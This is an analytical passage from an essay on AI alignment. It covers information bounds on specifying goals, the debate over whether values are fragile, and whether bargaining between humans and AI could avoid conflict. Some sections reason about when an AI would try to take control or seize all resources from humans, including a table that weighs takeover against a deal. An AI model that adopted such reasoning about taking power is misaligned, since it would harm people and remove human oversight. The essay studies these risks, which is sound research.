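Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most achievable outcome if it tried. D is the relative entropy between two probabilities, one set by the safety threshold and the other by how well an agent with a random goal would do. If these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.001, D is about 4 bits. The designer has to supply at least D/p bits, which is 4 billion bits, or about 500 megabytes, if p is one in a billion. The bound divides by p because naming one safe outcome doesn't help if the agent can't reach it, so the goal has to cover a huge number of alternatives.

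The theorem assumes that how good one outcome is can't be inferred from how good any other is. That is very unrealistic, since someone who dislikes one famine will dislike another. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes are sorted into groups whose members are equally good, and p is the chance of reaching a group. If a capable agent could almost always reach any group, the minimum in the example would fall from 4 billion bits to about 4. The researchers expect p to stay small because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. This expectation is the weakest part of the argument, because a broad group such as "people are healthy and free" might be reachable in almost any world.

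They also find that a weaker optimiser can do better than a stronger one with the same imperfect goal. Even if the designer supplies very little information, some goal combined with some limit on optimisation beats doing nothing useful. An agent that won a competition by optimising very hard may be the least likely to accept such a limit.

### The dispute over fragile values

Eliezer Yudkowsky's January 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* contains the best-known argument that values have to be almost exactly right. Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of AI, imagines a mind with nearly all human values except boredom. It finds the best experience it can and repeats it until the end of time. Another wants to feel that it has made a discovery or helped a friend, but doesn't care whether it really has. A third makes real discoveries, but nobody is conscious to enjoy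 them. Yudkowsky claims that there is more than one value whose loss alone would destroy nearly all the value of the future, though he accepts that losing some others would not.

These minds resemble the winner that spends nothing on y. Whether they would lose everything depends on how the parts of human values fit together. Suppose the value of the future is the product of ten factors. A winner that scores 90% on each gets only 35% of the best possible value, and one that scores zero on a single factor gets nothing. If the value is instead the average of the ten factors, both winners get 90%, as long as the second scores 100% on the other nine. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued in 2025 that a near-best future is a narrow target, which is much easier to believe if the factors multiply.

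*On the fragility of values* argues that values are fragile when someone is trying to define them but fairly robust once they are part of a utility function. Suppose an agent has exactly the right utility function U plus an unwanted extra goal W, which is never worth more than one unit. The agent would never give up more than one unit of U for the sake of W, so if one unit is a small loss, the world it creates will be good. This is another form of the earlier bound. The bound doesn't help when the agent's values omit an important component of U, because they can then be far from U.

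One reply to that post is that the world can contain plenty of something that nobody is trying to maximise. The modern economy produces a great deal of carbon dioxide that nobody wants, and an AI that didn't value knowledge for its own sake might still do a lot of science. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model excludes this possibility because every attribute competes with the others for resources. But useful by-products may not last. Yudkowsky expects most maximisers to explore only as much as is efficient and then spend most of their time on the best option they have found, so an AI might stop doing science once it knew enough.

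Katja Grace, an AI researcher, has objected that small differences in values may be harmless. The mathematics supports her if training gives an AI the right values with slightly wrong weights, and supports Yudkowsky if training leaves out whole values that others can't replace. The disagreement is partly about what kinds of mistakes training makes. An AI that learned a slightly odd idea of honesty might behave almost exactly like an honest one in any situation that people would recognise, but could behave very differently in a situation that only it could create.

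*Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) defines value fragility as the claim that slightly different values tend to lead to importantly different places under extreme optimisation. The claim isn't specific to AI, and Carlsmith asks whether it also applies between humans. For example, two people might both want everyone to be happy, but one wants the highest total happiness and the other wants the highest average. They would agree about most policies today. But if they had to choose between a trillion people, each with a happiness of 10, and a million people, each with a happiness of 11, the second person would choose the million. By the first person's standards, that choice would lose all but about a millionth of the available value.

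If most human differences are like this one, a future that one person optimised could be almost worthless to another, and a human winner would not be much safer than an AI with similar values. People might avoid this if their values would converge after enough thought, or if they optimised less hard. But the argument applies to humans as well as AI. Anyone who would trust a well-meaning stranger with the future, but not a nearly human AI, has to explain why, or accept that the AI's values differ from the stranger's more than they seem to.

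Fragility also affects how an AI would view a future run by humans. If slightly different values lead to very different futures, the AI would expect to lose almost everything with humans in charge, just as humans would with the AI in charge. That gives it a stronger reason to try to take control. It has much less to gain from control if its values and human values lead to similar futures.

### When power is divided

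In the scenarios so far, one agent makes all the decisions. Matthew Barnett, another AI researcher, argues that human and AI values don't need to match exactly if humans and AIs can trade and compromise. An AI that wants paperclips could work for wages and spend them on paperclips. Humans would keep their property, and the AI would get what it wanted without using up resources on a risky attempt to take over. In his view, AIs would also have reasons to protect the rule of law, since each generation will eventually be vulnerable to more capable successors.

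Suppose humans and an AI are dividing up the Earth and the rest of space. Humans value the Earth at 90 and space at 10, while the AI values the Earth at 1 and space at 99. If they fight, the AI has a 90% chance of winning everything, but the fight destroys a tenth of the value of what the winner gets.

| Result | Value to humans | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI controls everything without a fight | 0 | 100 |
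| Fight (average result) | 9 | 81 |
| Humans keep the Earth and the AI gets space | 90 | 99 |

The deal is the Nash bargaining solution, and both sides greatly prefer it to a fight. Humans lose only 10% of the best possible value, even though the AI is much stronger and shares none of their values.

The deal depends on the AI having something to lose by fighting. If it were certain to win and fighting destroyed nothing, it could get 100 by fighting and only 99 by agreeing, so it would take the Earth as well. If its chance of winning were 99.5% instead, it would leave humans at most half the Earth. Barnett's argument therefore works best while no agent is overwhelmingly powerful. An agreement made at that stage also has to survive later changes in power, because an AI that is slightly ahead today might be certain to win in fifty years.

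The conflict would also be less severe if the AI put even a little weight on what humans want. An AI that valued the Earth's survival under human control at more than 1 would leave the Earth to humans even if it were certain to win.

When two agents have nearly matching values, a very small share of the power can be enough for one of them to avoid most of the loss. Suppose the judge again has utility x^0.99 · y^0.01, and neither agent cares who pays for x or y. If the winner controls 99% of the budget and spends it on x, and the judge spends the other 1% on y, the result is exactly the split the judge would have chosen with the whole budget. Even with only a billionth of the budget, the judge could get a utility of 0.81, compared with 0 if it had no budget.

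This works because the winner already spends money on most of what the judge wants. If the judge wanted only y and valued every unit equally, 1% of the budget would buy only 1% of the best possible outcome. This also works only if the winner doesn't interfere with the judge's spending.

Dividing power among more agents doesn't help if they all neglect the same thing. Ten agents that each control a tenth of the budget and care only about x will still spend nothing on y. An eleventh agent that cares about y could change this even if its budget were tiny. It could also sell the others something they need to produce x and spend the proceeds on y.
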